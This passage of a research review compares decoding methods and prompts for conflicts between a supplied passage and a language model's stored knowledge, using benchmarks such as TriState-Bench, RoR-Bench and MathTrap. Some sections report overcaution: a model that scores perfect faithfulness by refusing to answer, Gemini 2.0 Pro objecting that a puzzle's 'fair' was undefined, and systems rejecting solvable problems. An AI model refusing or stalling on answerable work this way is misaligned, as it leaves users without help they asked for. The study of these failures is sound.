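CAD lost 5.55 points on the non-conflicting questions, but its overall score rose slightly because most questions counted as conflicting (about 77%, as implied by the overall figures). COIECD avoided most of that loss. It did less well on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy on non-conflicting questions fell from 96.54% to 90.80%, close to CAD's 89.33%. However, OPT-6.7B, a weaker model, gained 8 points from CAD on the non-conflicting Natural Questions.

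The published formula has a weakness because the entropy of the prior is the same for every token at a given step, so it cancels out when the method normalizes the values. The test then depends only on the token probabilities when the passage is included. It effectively checks whether any other likely token has more than a quarter of the most likely token's probability.

This test can trigger the contrast when it isn't needed and can also miss a real conflict. In the earlier weekday example, Friday's 0.25 is more than a quarter of Thursday's 0.70, so COIECD would apply the full contrast at α = 1 and choose Friday, the same mistake as CAD. But if a model gives a familiar wrong answer a probability of 0.80 and the passage's answer 0.10, COIECD detects no conflict and leaves the error in place. Missed conflicts like this would help explain why COIECD raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on NQ-SWAP only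 from 47.81% to 51.16% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### AdaCAD: a new α for every token

AdaCAD keeps the CAD formula but sets α at each step to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ. For a prior P and a full-prompt distribution Q, the method first averages the two to get M, then calculates

α = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. AdaCAD therefore never applies a stronger contrast than CAD does at α = 1.

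In the weekday example, suppose a third word has a probability of 0.05 in both runs. The calculation for Thursday, Friday and the third word is:

- P = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05)
- Q = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05)
- M = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05)
- D(P ‖ M) ≈ 0.074
- D(Q ‖ M) ≈ 0.049
- α ≈ 0.06

This is far below 0.55, the α at which Friday's score overtakes Thursday's. Thursday scores about 0.69 and Friday about 0.28, so the right answer, Thursday, still ranks first.

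A small α can also leave errors uncorrected. In the alphabet example, where the model should skip D, AdaCAD sets α to about 0.09 if the other letters keep the same probabilities. Correcting the answer requires an α of about 0.12, so the model still writes D. AdaCAD gives the two examples nearly the same α, although only one answer needs correcting.

The divergence measures only how far apart the distributions are. Swapping P and Q gives the same α, so we cannot tell from α which distribution favors the right answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that no symmetric measure can settle a conflict between a passage and a model's knowledge, and reports that tests of thirteen methods on two models support this.

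On Llama3-8B, AdaCAD avoided most of CAD's losses. It scored 82.50% on TriviaQA and 53.00% on TabMWP, compared with 85.70% and 52.20% for greedy decoding. But its gain over greedy decoding on NQ-SWAP, where it scored 62.34%, was only about half of CAD's. AdaCAD averaged 62.6% on the five ordinary datasets, slightly below greedy decoding's 62.9%, so its higher average than greedy decoding across all six came entirely from NQ-SWAP.

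The divergence also stays above zero when there is no conflict. Wang and colleagues found that the largest α within each of Llama3-70B's answers averaged 0.45 on NQ-SWAP and 0.28 on NQ-SYNTH. For summaries and other long texts, they set a minimum α of 0.3, because the divergence tends to be low in the first few words. That minimum brings back some of the risk. In the earlier version of the weekday example with a more confident prior, where Thursday starts at 0.98, an α of 0.29 is enough to make Friday win.

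### CoCoA: confidence as well as disagreement

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, added measures of confidence to help separate useful evidence from noise. Their method uses three signals:

- Rényi divergence, another measure of how far the two distributions differ, with a setting that makes it more sensitive to unlikely tokens.
- The entropy gap, which is how much the passage reduces the model's uncertainty.
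- Peakedness, which is the lead of the most likely token over the runner-up when the passage is present.

The first two signals form a conflict score s between 0 and 1. CoCoA combines s with the peakedness m to get a weight λ, then mixes the two distributions as p_ctx^λ · p_pri^(1−λ). A strong conflict and a confident prediction from the passage are both meant to move λ toward 1.

The table compares the methods on Llama3-70B. The scores come from Wang and colleagues, except CoCoA's, which come from Khandelwal and colleagues. The last column, calculated from the two scores, shows what share of questions would have to involve a conflict for each method to match greedy decoding.

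| Method | NQ-SWAP (conflict) | NQ-SYNTH (agreement) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 51.6 | 88.2 | |
| CAD, α = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 | 46% |
| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 | None |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 | 14% |
| CoCoA | 80.8 | 86.6 | 5% |

AdaCAD and CoCoA differ by one question out of 500 on NQ-SYNTH. They differ much more on NQ-SWAP, where CoCoA gains as much accuracy as CAD and avoids almost all of CAD's loss.

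The published formula does not explain that result. It sets

λ = σ(5 log m + log((1 − s)/s))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. As the conflict score s rises, (1 − s)/s falls, so a stronger conflict reduces the weight on the passage, which is the opposite of the stated intention. A second problem is that λ always lies between 0 and 1, which makes the mixture an interpolation, so it cannot overturn a familiar answer that both runs rank first. Many errors on NQ-SWAP should be of exactly this kind, yet Khandelwal and colleagues report that fixing λ at 0.5 raised Llama3-8B's score from 47.81% to 62.50%.

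Jiang and colleagues found a likely explanation in CoCoA's public code. The code fixes λ at 0.5 and adds a contrast term that is missing from the paper's formula. Together, these make the method equivalent to CAD with a fixed α of 0.5. If the reported scores came from this code, they are not evidence for adaptive weighting. Jiang and colleagues also could not reproduce CoCoA's apparent safety when they ran the code, as Llama3-8B's score on TriviaQA fell from 54.40% to 39.00%.

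### Methods from 2026

Newer methods try to target the contrast more precisely. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes a method that predicts conflicts from the model's attention (the internal weights that link each word to earlier ones) and adjusts the contrast to their severity. Another method, *FIDES* (2026), concentrated the contrast on the answers when tested on NQ-SWAP, with an average α of 0.842 on answer tokens and 0.252 on function words such as "the". But NQ-SWAP contains only conflicts, so this test doesn't measure how well FIDES leaves correct answers alone.

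Tao and Agrawal built three sets of 300 questions each. In the first, the model already knew the answer and the passage restated it. In the second, the model knew the answer but the passage contained a distracting detail, such as a nearby year. In the third, the model answered correctly only with the passage.

Their method, NWCAD, chooses between the two runs instead of always combining them. If the distributions are similar and the model is confident without the passage, NWCAD uses the no-passage probabilities unchanged. Otherwise it decodes normally with the passage, switching to a contrastive method only if no token is clearly the most likely. In the Dumbledore example, NWCAD kept the right answer, while AdaCAD and CoCoA made the same error as CAD.

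Across the combined sets, NWCAD beat CAD by 26 to 42 points, AdaCAD by 7 to 14 and CoCoA by 22 to 32, depending on the model. The researchers chose its thresholds on the same question sets using Llama-3.1-8B, which may inflate the results for that model. They reused those thresholds for the other two models, where NWCAD beat AdaCAD by 7 to 8 points.

Using the no-passage run protects a correct prior, but it would also protect a wrong one. In the alphabet example, the distributions are similar and the model is confident in D without the instruction, so NWCAD's rule would output D. Tao and Agrawal designed the method for passages, which a model can often do without, but an instruction serves no purpose if the model ignores it.

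The contrast itself contributed little to NWCAD's results. The method used it for only 1% to 2% of tokens. In a smaller test with 100 questions per set, Tao and Agrawal removed the contrast entirely and kept only the choice between the two runs. Accuracy stayed at 85% with restated answers and 31% with distracting passages. The model scored 50% on the same questions without any passage, so the distracting passages still lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points.

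## What happens when the background knowledge was right and the text was wrong?

Suppose a user supplies a biography that wrongly calls John Adams the first US president, then asks who the first president was. A model that follows the text will answer Adams, even if it knows the answer is George Washington. Jiang and colleagues put 400 questions of this kind to each of four open models. With greedy decoding and no contrastive decoding, the models gave the true answer 1.00% to 5.25% of the time, although they had answered the same questions correctly without the passages.

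### When a reader should depart from the text

Literal-prompt methods work best when the supplied text is accurate, is meant literally and contains all the information needed to answer. Many everyday prompts don't meet all three conditions.

Some passages contain errors, and a passage can mislead even without a false statement. Tao and Agrawal asked a model when the United States normalized relations with China, and it correctly answered January 1, 1979. When they added a passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978, it answered 1978 with both ordinary decoding and CAD. Distracting passages also lowered the accuracy of two closed models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

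Users make mistakes in their prompts. Someone who asks how long to roast a chicken at 400 °C almost certainly means 400 °F, because few home ovens get anywhere near 400 °C. A charitable reader answers the question the user meant to ask. Making that correction requires background knowledge, as does reading "prios" as "priors".

Charitable reading can also go wrong. A proofreader has to report a typo as it stands, and correcting the wording of the altered problem about two cars is a mistake. A model often can't tell from the words alone whether an oddity is a slip. The safest approach is to make the most likely correction and state it ("assuming you mean 400 °F"), so the user can object.

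Many questions also need facts that the prompt leaves out. For example, an airline's rules in the prompt may limit liquids in hand luggage to 100 ml containers. To tell a passenger whether a bottle of wine is allowed, the model must already know that wine bottles usually hold 750 ml.

### Tasks that need the passage, stored knowledge or both

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested how the same conflict between a model's background knowledge and a text affects different tasks. They first recorded each model's own answers, keeping only those it gave consistently across several phrasings. They then wrote passages that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction gave Mars's gravity as the cause and the absurd one gave a dance party.

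When the task called for stored knowledge only, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with one that contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% with one that contradicted it absurdly. When the task called for the passage only, the model scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. The same model therefore relied on each source in tasks that called for only the other. Adding an explanation of why the passage contradicted the model's stored knowledge improved performance on the passage-only task and reduced it on the stored-knowledge task.

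Other tasks required the model to use two sources. In one, it had to report its own view alongside the passage's. In another, it had to present the answers from two conflicting passages. On the two-passage task, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was absurd. These tests measure whether a model uses the source the task calls for, which does not always make its answer correct. The plausible contradictions came from datasets in which a question has more than one acceptable answer.

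A plainly wrong passage has a similar effect. For questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could answer without help, *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reports scores of 86% to 94% with correct passages and 20% to 32% with wrong ones.

### Prompts that demand strict faithfulness

Some users want answers only from the passage, for instance when they ask about a contract. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) defines a strict test of this. The model must answer when the passage contains the key information and decline when it does not, even if it could answer correctly from memory.

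Telling a model not to make things up can raise its faithfulness score without making it more useful. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) found that such instructions pushed most models toward near-perfect faithfulness. But ChatGPT-5-mini's high scores on complex texts probably came from refusing to answer. A model that refuses every question scores 100% because it never invents anything.

*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) compared strict and skeptical instructions on the same questions and passages. Without a passage, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 91.5% of the study's NQ-SWAP questions. With the false passage and a warning that it might be misleading, the model gave the true answer to only 42.0%. When told to follow the passage strictly, it gave the passage's answer to 63.0%.

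### How TriState-Bench sorts its questions

A false passage tests whether a model can hold on to the truth only if the model knew the truth to begin with. Jiang and colleagues therefore built TriState-Bench, a benchmark that checks each model's knowledge before it assigns the questions:

1. The researchers collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. Each fact has three differently worded questions, a correct passage and a passage with a false answer of the same type.
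2. The model answers all three questions without a passage, once with greedy decoding and several times with random sampling. A question counts as known if the greedy answer contains the right name and enough of the sampled answers do too. It counts as unknown if the greedy answer is wrong and few sampled answers are right.
3. A fact enters the benchmark only if the model knows the answer to all three questions or to none of them. Mixed and uncertain cases drop out.
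4. The researchers pair each remaining fact with a passage and draw 400 items for each of three states.

| State | Model's own answer | Passage | What a correct response requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Wrong | Right | Following the passage |
| Resistance | Right | Wrong | Keeping the prior answer |
| Agreement | Right | Right | Leaving the answer alone |

The benchmark leaves out cases where both the model and the passage are wrong, since no mixture of the two could reliably produce the truth. Cases must be sorted separately for each model because the models' knowledge differs. The share of facts that a model consistently got wrong ranged from 11.1% to 20.3%.

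### Ordinary decoding already fails the resistance items

The table shows exact-match scores, in percent, for base Llama3-8B. As before, τ = 0 is the prior, τ = 1 is ordinary decoding, and τ above 1 is contrast.

| Decoding | τ | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no passage | 0 | 2.00 | 91.50 | 91.00 |
| Interpolation | 0.25 | 10.50 | 71.00 | 92.50 |
| Interpolation | 0.5 | 40.75 | 42.50 | 89.25 |
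| Interpolation | 0.75 | 70.50 | 17.75 | 81.75 |
| Greedy with passage | 1 | 59.50 | 4.50 | 64.75 |
| CAD, α = 0.25 | 1.25 | 44.50 | 1.50 | 41.50 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 2 | 21.75 | 0.75 | 21.25 |

On resistance items, adding the wrong passage cut the score from 91.50% to 4.50%, a loss of 87 points. CAD at α = 1 lowered it by another 3.75 points, so about 96% of the total loss occurred before CAD was applied. But few correct answers remained by then, and CAD eliminated five sixths of them. On agreement items, where ordinary decoding still got most answers right, CAD lowered the score by 43.5 points.

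The other three models showed a similar pattern on resistance items. The models followed the passage even when it contradicted very familiar facts. For example, when a passage named Lyon as the capital of France, all four models answered Lyon with greedy decoding. Familiarity may still make this error less likely, since *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that five models were all less likely to follow a contradicting document when the fact was better known.

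The wording of the prompt complicates these results. The models had to answer "using only the references listed below", and the only reference gave Lyon as the answer. A model that answered Lyon followed the prompt, but the benchmark counts that answer as wrong. The resistance score therefore measures how often a model disregards the instruction and gives the true answer. As before, whether that is desirable depends on the task.

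### Why CAD lost on correction items too

The drop from 59.50% to 21.75% on correction items is harder to explain, because CAD was designed for such items, where the passage is right and the model's own answer is wrong. On NQ-SWAP, CAD had raised the same model's score by 30 points.

Part of the reason is that CAD had less to correct. Greedy decoding with the passage scored between 86.50% and 91.25% on the correction items for the other three models, so the passage alone was usually enough. Many NQ-SWAP passages contradict facts that a model has learned well, and the model can still give the learned answer with the passage in the prompt. The correction items involve facts that the model has not learned, so it may not strongly favor any answer without the passage, which would leave little for CAD's contrast with the prior to counteract.

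Scoring explains more of the drop. An exact match requires the answer and nothing else. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B under strong contrast began with the right answer, Sudan, but then kept copying the passage, so it scored zero. Jiang and colleagues also report F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. On correction items, F1 fell from 70.79 to 41.07, a large drop but smaller than the one in exact match. F1 also penalizes length, so a correct one-word answer followed by 19 other words scores about 10 out of 100.

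The benchmark's calibration suggests that exact match can miss many correct answers. To sort the facts, the researchers accepted any answer that contained the right name. On questions that had passed this check, Mistral-7B scored only 71.75% by exact match without a passage, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.25%. The change in scoring probably explains most of the shortfall from 100%. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered in full sentences and scored 1.25% on the whole benchmark with greedy decoding, compared with 58.83% for the base version.

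A language model acting as judge could accept longer answers, but its own background knowledge can affect its grading. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends motor oil for toothache. A model reported this advice faithfully, as the task required, but the judge, GPT-4o, marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful. In a check of 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the graders agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement).

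Exact match cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also used it when they measured CAD's gain on NQ-SWAP. The two set-ups must differ in some other way, since even with greedy decoding, Llama3-8B scored 85.70% on TriviaQA in their test and 54.40% in the later one. The later test put the instruction before the passage instead of after it and capped answers at 32 tokens, but neither study isolates the cause. A fair comparison would run NQ-SWAP and the correction items with the same prompt and scoring, and count wrong answers separately from those that are merely too long.

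### The retest on ordinary datasets

The same experiments covered Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TabMWP, whose passages and tables are generally reliable. The table gives each method's average exact-match score on the four datasets, calculated from the published results for base models. The last column shows Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), the researchers' own method.

| Model | Greedy | CAD, α = 1 | COIECD | CoCoA | AdaCAD | ARR |
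|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 33.5 | 12.8 | 21.8 | 24.2 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.8 | 12.5 | 26.1 | 11.3 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 | 11.5 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| Llama2-13B | 37.6 | 23.5 | 33.5 | 32.9 | 37.9 | 36.7 |

AdaCAD lost the least of the earlier decoders. Its scores fell 2 to 3 points on three models and rose 0.3 on Llama2-13B. CoCoA lost between 5 and 20 points, and on HotpotQA it reduced Qwen2.5-7B from 28.98% to 6.82%. The CoCoA results are for its public code, not the adaptive formula in its paper. Neither method helped with false passages. On the resistance items, AdaCAD scored at most 3.25% and CoCoA at most 1.50%.

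Separate tests support the general pattern, though with smaller losses for CAD. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* found that CAD's accuracy averaged 8.1% below greedy decoding when few questions involved a conflict. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) examined the remaining errors by type and found that COIECD reduced the type it handled best by an average of 8.6%, but misreadings of the passage rose by as much as 12.8%.

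The widest comparison is *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven techniques, including prompts, extra training, changes to the model's internal attention and two contrastive decoders, on 11 models. Each model received relevant, contradicting and irrelevant passages. On irrelevant passages, it scored a point for keeping the answer it gave without any passage. On the two realistic datasets, the average net gain over ordinary use was close to zero, because techniques that improved results with one kind of passage worsened them with another. *CUB* tuned the settings for the best average across all three kinds, so the trade-off did not come from tuning for conflicts alone.

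Several of the same techniques scored almost perfectly on a simpler dataset of one-sentence contradictions, so testing them only on that dataset would not have revealed the drawback.

### Adaptive Regime Routing

ARR is designed to select, at each token, whether to move the model's output toward the passage or back toward the prior. It runs the model with and without the passage, then makes two calculations.

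The confidence gate compares the highest probability in each run. If the run with the passage is more confident, ARR moves past ordinary decoding, as CAD does. Otherwise it moves back toward the prior. The distance s is the same divergence that sets α in AdaCAD:

- τ = 1 + s if max p_ctx > max p_pri
- τ = 1 − s otherwise

As with AdaCAD, the contrast is never stronger than CAD at α = 1, and the retreat never goes further than the prior itself.

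The gate can recover the correct answer in the presidents example. Suppose the model gives Washington a probability of 0.95 and Adams 0.03 without the passage, but Washington 0.35 and Adams 0.60 with it. Greedy decoding with the passage answers Adams. The top probability is lower with the passage (0.60 against 0.95), so ARR moves back toward the prior. The divergence is about 0.34, which makes τ about 0.66, and Washington ends up about twice as likely as Adams.

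If the false passage is more convincing and raises the probability of Adams to 0.97, the passage run is the more confident one, and ARR pushes further toward the wrong answer. Confidence measures how concentrated a prediction is, and a clear false statement can concentrate it as much as a true one.

The next table compares greedy decoding with ARR on TriState-Bench, in percent.

| Model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
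|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.50 → 75.00 | 4.50 → 33.25 | 64.75 → 76.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.25 → 88.00 | 5.25 → 22.50 | 82.75 → 82.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.50 → 85.75 | 1.00 → 15.75 | 86.00 → 88.25 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.50 → 84.25 | 1.75 → 17.00 | 93.75 → 93.75 |

Resistance improved on all four models, to between 15.75% and 33.25%, but even the best model got about two thirds of the items wrong. Three of the models lost 2 to 4 points on correction.

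The overall average can hide a failure to use the passage, because the model's own answer is right in two of the three equally sized states. Llama3-8B averaged 61.67% with ARR, but ignoring every passage would have averaged 61.50%, despite scoring only 2.00% on the correction items. For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, ARR averaged about 14 to 16 points higher than ignoring the passage.

Most of the benefit comes from choosing a direction. With a constant strength of 0.5 instead of a variable one, Qwen2.5-7B still averaged 59.9% on TriState-Bench, compared with 63.3% for the full method and 54.8% for AdaCAD. One alternative gate, which checked whether the two runs favor different tokens, was barely better than chance at telling correction from resistance, since the runs can disagree in both states.

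The gate causes losses when the passage or instruction is right but leaves the model less confident. On Natural Questions, ARR lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.35% to 48.38%. The same loss would occur in the earlier alphabet example, where the instruction to skip D lowers the top probability from 0.80 to 0.50. ARR would move back toward the prior and make the prior override slightly worse, reducing the odds of the correct letter E against D from 0.80 to about 0.7.

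ARR had mixed results on instruction-tuned models. It raised Llama3-8B's resistance score from 0.75% to 24.50% and its benchmark average by almost 6 points. For Llama2-13B, resistance rose from 0.50% to 11.00%, but correction fell from 77.00% to 59.20% and the average dropped by 6 points. ARR also needs the model's logits, so it cannot run on closed models whose providers return only text.

### Using the user's intent

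ARR chooses a direction from probabilities alone, and they do not show whether the user wants the truth or the document's version of it. Jin and colleagues add that information in a method called Intent-Guided Decoding. It starts from the model's ordinary response to the full prompt and adjusts each token's probability:

p_user(y) · (p_ctx(y) / p_mem(y))^λ

Here p_ctx comes from a prompt to follow a relevant extract from the passage, and p_mem comes from prompts to answer from memory. A positive λ favors the passage, and a negative λ favors memory. The method starts by assuming a 90% chance that the answer should follow the passage when the user asks for strict faithfulness, and a 30% chance when the user asks for the truth. Each source's confidence can then shift the balance. Before these steps, a separate filter can substitute the answer from memory if the model strongly prefers it.

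On NQ-SWAP, the method raised Qwen2.5-14B's share of true answers from 42.0% to 77.0% under the skeptical instruction, and its share of answers that followed the passage from 63.0% to 81.0% under the strict instruction. A decoder that always favored the passage, or always favored background knowledge, would be unlikely to improve both.

The skeptical instruction improved truthfulness, but it lowered accuracy when the passage was right. The drop ranged from 0.6 to 7.2 points and appeared in all five models tested, on all three datasets with correct passages. The method overcorrected in the other direction, sometimes replacing a correct answer from the passage with a worse one from memory.

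The method also depends on knowing whether the user wants a true answer or one that follows the passage. In the experiments, each prompt stated this and the researchers set the starting assumption to match. Without that setting, Qwen2.5-14B's average on the conflict datasets fell from 73.7% to 63.1% for true answers and from 90.1% to 83.4% for answers that followed the passage. Users who paste in an article and ask a question usually don't say which they want, so a deployed system would have to infer it first.

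## Do instructions to read literally, or to expect traps, hurt ordinary questions?

An instruction to read literally has little effect on most models' accuracy on ordinary questions, but it made one model lose nearly half of its correct answers. Unlike contrastive decoding, instructions can also be used on closed models. Yan and colleagues tested one such instruction on ordinary and modified questions from RoR-Bench, the benchmark that includes the questions about the two cars and the drifting boat.

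### RoR-Bench and the "Forced Correct" instruction

RoR-Bench has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. Seventeen people collected classic puzzles from the internet, mostly brain teasers and reasoning puzzles for children, and changed each one slightly so that it needed a different solution. Changing only the numbers did not count. Moderators checked that every altered problem had a single reasonable answer. For 32 of the altered text problems, the correct answer is that no solution exists.

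The researchers gave the text problems to 23 models and ran two of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each model answered every problem five times with random sampling, and GPT-4o marked each answer right or wrong against a reference. GPT-4o was also prone to prior override, and it disputed the altered problem instead of grading the response unless the researchers instructed it not to question the reference answer.

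The researchers then repeated the test, starting each problem with the literal-reading instruction quoted earlier, which they call "Forced Correct". The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the models, without and with the instruction.

| Model | Unaltered problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.08 → 86.21 | 29.87 → 41.01 |
| Hunyuan Turbo-S | 86.08 → 86.58 | 19.36 → 17.34 |
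| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.46 → 86.08 | 22.66 → 26.33 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.89 → 78.99 | 26.59 → 37.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.34 → 72.41 | 26.83 → 35.44 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 62.41 → 55.70 | 18.10 → 23.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.67 → 61.77 | 21.39 → 27.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.90 → 44.43 | 20.89 → 31.89 |

Yan and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of 3.24 points on the unaltered problems and rose by an average of about 5 points on the altered ones. The median loss on the unaltered problems was only 0.8 points across all 25 sets of results, and six scores on them rose slightly. Gemini 2.0 Pro alone accounts for about half of the total loss. A model's gain on the altered problems does not predict its loss on the unaltered ones. Both o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro gained 11 points on the altered problems, but on the unaltered ones o1 lost nothing and Gemini 2.0 Pro lost 37 points.

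Random variation between tries does not explain the large losses. With greedy decoding, the instruction lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on unaltered problems by the same amount, from 78.48% to 41.14%. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 84.17% of the unaltered problems at least once in five tries without the instruction, but only 70.89% with it. So on at least 13% of the problems, it went from at least one correct answer in five tries to none.

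Extended reasoning seemed to reduce both the instruction's harm on unaltered problems and its benefit on altered ones. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 11.9 points on unaltered problems and gained 6.1 on altered ones. With it, the model lost 2.5 and gained 3.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss shrank from 4.9 points to 0.8, and its gain from 8.6 to 4.2.

### How a strict reading became a refusal

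Yan and colleagues found that in the spoiled answers, models often became too strict about how a problem was worded. Their example is the coin game mentioned earlier. A stranger in a library hands you two identical coins and proposes that you each show one side. If both of you show heads, she pays you 3 yuan. If both show tails, she pays you 1 yuan. Otherwise you pay her 2 yuan. Is the game fair?

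Mathematically, the game favours the stranger, because the players choose which side to show. If she shows heads three times in eight, you lose an average of an eighth of a yuan per round whatever you do. If the coins landed at random, you would break even, since you would win 3 yuan a quarter of the time, win 1 yuan a quarter of the time and lose 2 yuan half the time.

The instruction to follow the wording led Gemini 2.0 Pro to object that "fair" was undefined and to state that the problem had not asked whether the game was fair, although the problem's last sentence asks exactly that.

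Most everyday questions contain words as loose as "fair", which readers interpret using background knowledge. Under the instruction, the model must read the whole problem literally, with no guidance on which gaps it may still fill. To solve the altered car problem, though, a model only has to take one phrase literally, and it can still interpret everything else.

### An average of zero on image problems

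For the image problems, many of which show famous optical illusions, the mean change in accuracy on the unaltered versions was 0.00 points because losses and gains canceled out. Accuracy fell in ten of the 17 sets of results and rose in seven. GPT-4.5 dropped from 91.23% to 77.19%, while SenseChat-Vision rose from 56.84% to 72.63%.

For several models, the instruction raised the score on one kind of image problem and lowered it on the other. GPT-4.5 lost 14 points on unaltered problems but gained 23 on altered ones, while Amazon's Nova-Pro gained 10 on unaltered problems and lost 15 on altered ones. The instruction more likely changed how readily each model gave the familiar answer than how well it saw the pictures, since a change in how well it saw them should have moved both scores the same way. In one published pair, about whether a pattern gets darker from top to bottom, the right answer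 is yes for the original and no for the altered version, so a general drift toward "yes" or "no" would raise one score and lower the other. Yan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and with only 57 pairs, a single problem is worth 1.75 points.

### MathTrap and a warning about unsolvable problems

A warning about one specific danger did less damage. In *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2024) told models: "Note that this problem may be unsolvable or has no solution." Their benchmark, MathTrap, introduces a contradiction or a gap into ordinary mathematics problems. One original problem asks for the solution of x² + x = 3, and the altered version asks for the integer solution, which does not exist. A response to an altered problem counted as correct only if it identified the trap.

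They tested the warning alone and with worked examples. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores of 13 models with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Added to the prompt | Unaltered problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | −0.6 | +7.5 |
| Warning and one altered example | −2.0 | +2.8 |
| Warning and five examples (two unaltered, three altered) | +5.6 | +17.5 |

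With the warning alone, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 50.3% on altered problems and from 70.3% to 72.1% on unaltered ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the warning does not affect accuracy on ordinary problems. This is about right on average, but Kimi's accuracy on unaltered problems fell from 46.1% to 41.4%, and that of the base version of Llama 3 70B fell from 37.5% to 30.0%.

The result also depends on the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on unaltered problems stayed at 40.5% when GPT-4 graded the answers, but fell from 37.8% to 29.7% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded them.

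Examples of both kinds may help because they show a model when not to object. One of the two ordinary examples asks how many prime numbers can be divided by 39, which sounds like a trap but has a valid answer, 0. However, the experiment does not isolate the benefit of mixing, because the mixed prompt also contained four more examples than the other prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also gave the problems to 43 science and engineering students, who identified 83.8% of the traps without a warning and 95.1% with one. This is weaker evidence for warnings than it looks, because the researchers warned only the students who had missed a trap and let them try again, which meant the score could not fall. They did not repeat the ordinary problems with the warning.

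### Instruction compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on trap problems lowered accuracy on ordinary questions more than the warning did. Zhao and colleagues added 1,000 sets of problems, which GPT-4 had paraphrased from 105 hand-written ones, to the training data for Llemma, an open mathematics model. Accuracy on unaltered problems fell from 20.8% to 13.3% when the training data included a small set of ordinary problems, and from 41.4% to 33.3% when that set was much larger.

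The researchers had also tried their prompts on the version of Llemma with the larger base, which allows a direct comparison on one model.

| Method | Unaltered problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 6.4 |
| Warning | 42.7 | 9.9 |
| Warning and one altered example | 32.2 | 7.9 |
| Warning and five mixed examples | 33.3 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuning on trap problems | 33.3 | 29.1 |

The warning was harmless here but helped little. The fine-tuned model found over four times as many traps as the untreated model but scored 8 points lower on ordinary problems. The worked examples lowered the score on ordinary problems by about as much as fine-tuning did and had almost no benefit, even though the mixed examples had helped most other models.

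The gain from fine-tuning is uncertain because the judges disagreed about it. On altered problems, GPT-4 gave the fine-tuned model a score of 29.1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it 11.6%. For the model with the smaller training base, Claude gave the higher score, 34.2% compared with 12.4% from GPT-4.

Fine-tuning need not reduce ordinary accuracy. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) compared training on solvable problems alone with training that also covered unsolvable ones. Training on solvable problems alone raised accuracy on them from 15.9% to 39.6%, but lowered the share of unsolvable problems the model recognized from 34.6% to 4.1%. Training on both kinds raised accuracy on solvable problems to 51.3% and recognition of unsolvable ones to 58.9%. Zhao and colleagues' training sets also paired each trap with its ordinary original, so including both kinds is probably not enough.

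### When "unsolvable" becomes an allowed answer

Telling a model to reject problems that seem unsolvable can make it worse at solving ordinary ones. In preliminary experiments for *VC Search*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested models on well-defined problems and on ill-defined ones, which have missing or contradictory conditions. They compared prompts that dealt with only one kind of problem with a mixed prompt, which told the model to solve the problem but reject it if it seemed unsolvable. With the mixed prompt, models became worse at both solving and rejecting, and the conflict between the two tasks was sharper in smaller models.

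In their own method, VCSearch, a language model translates the problem into variables and constraints, revising them one variable at a time. A separate solver checks whether all the constraints can hold at once. If they cannot, the system rejects the problem.

This approach can overcorrect too. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method rejected 74.8% of ill-defined problems and solved 77.8% of well-defined ones. Removing the step that gives the search a good first translation raised the rejection rate to 90.0%, which would look like an improvement on a test of ill-defined problems alone, but it cut accuracy on well-defined problems to 22.8%.

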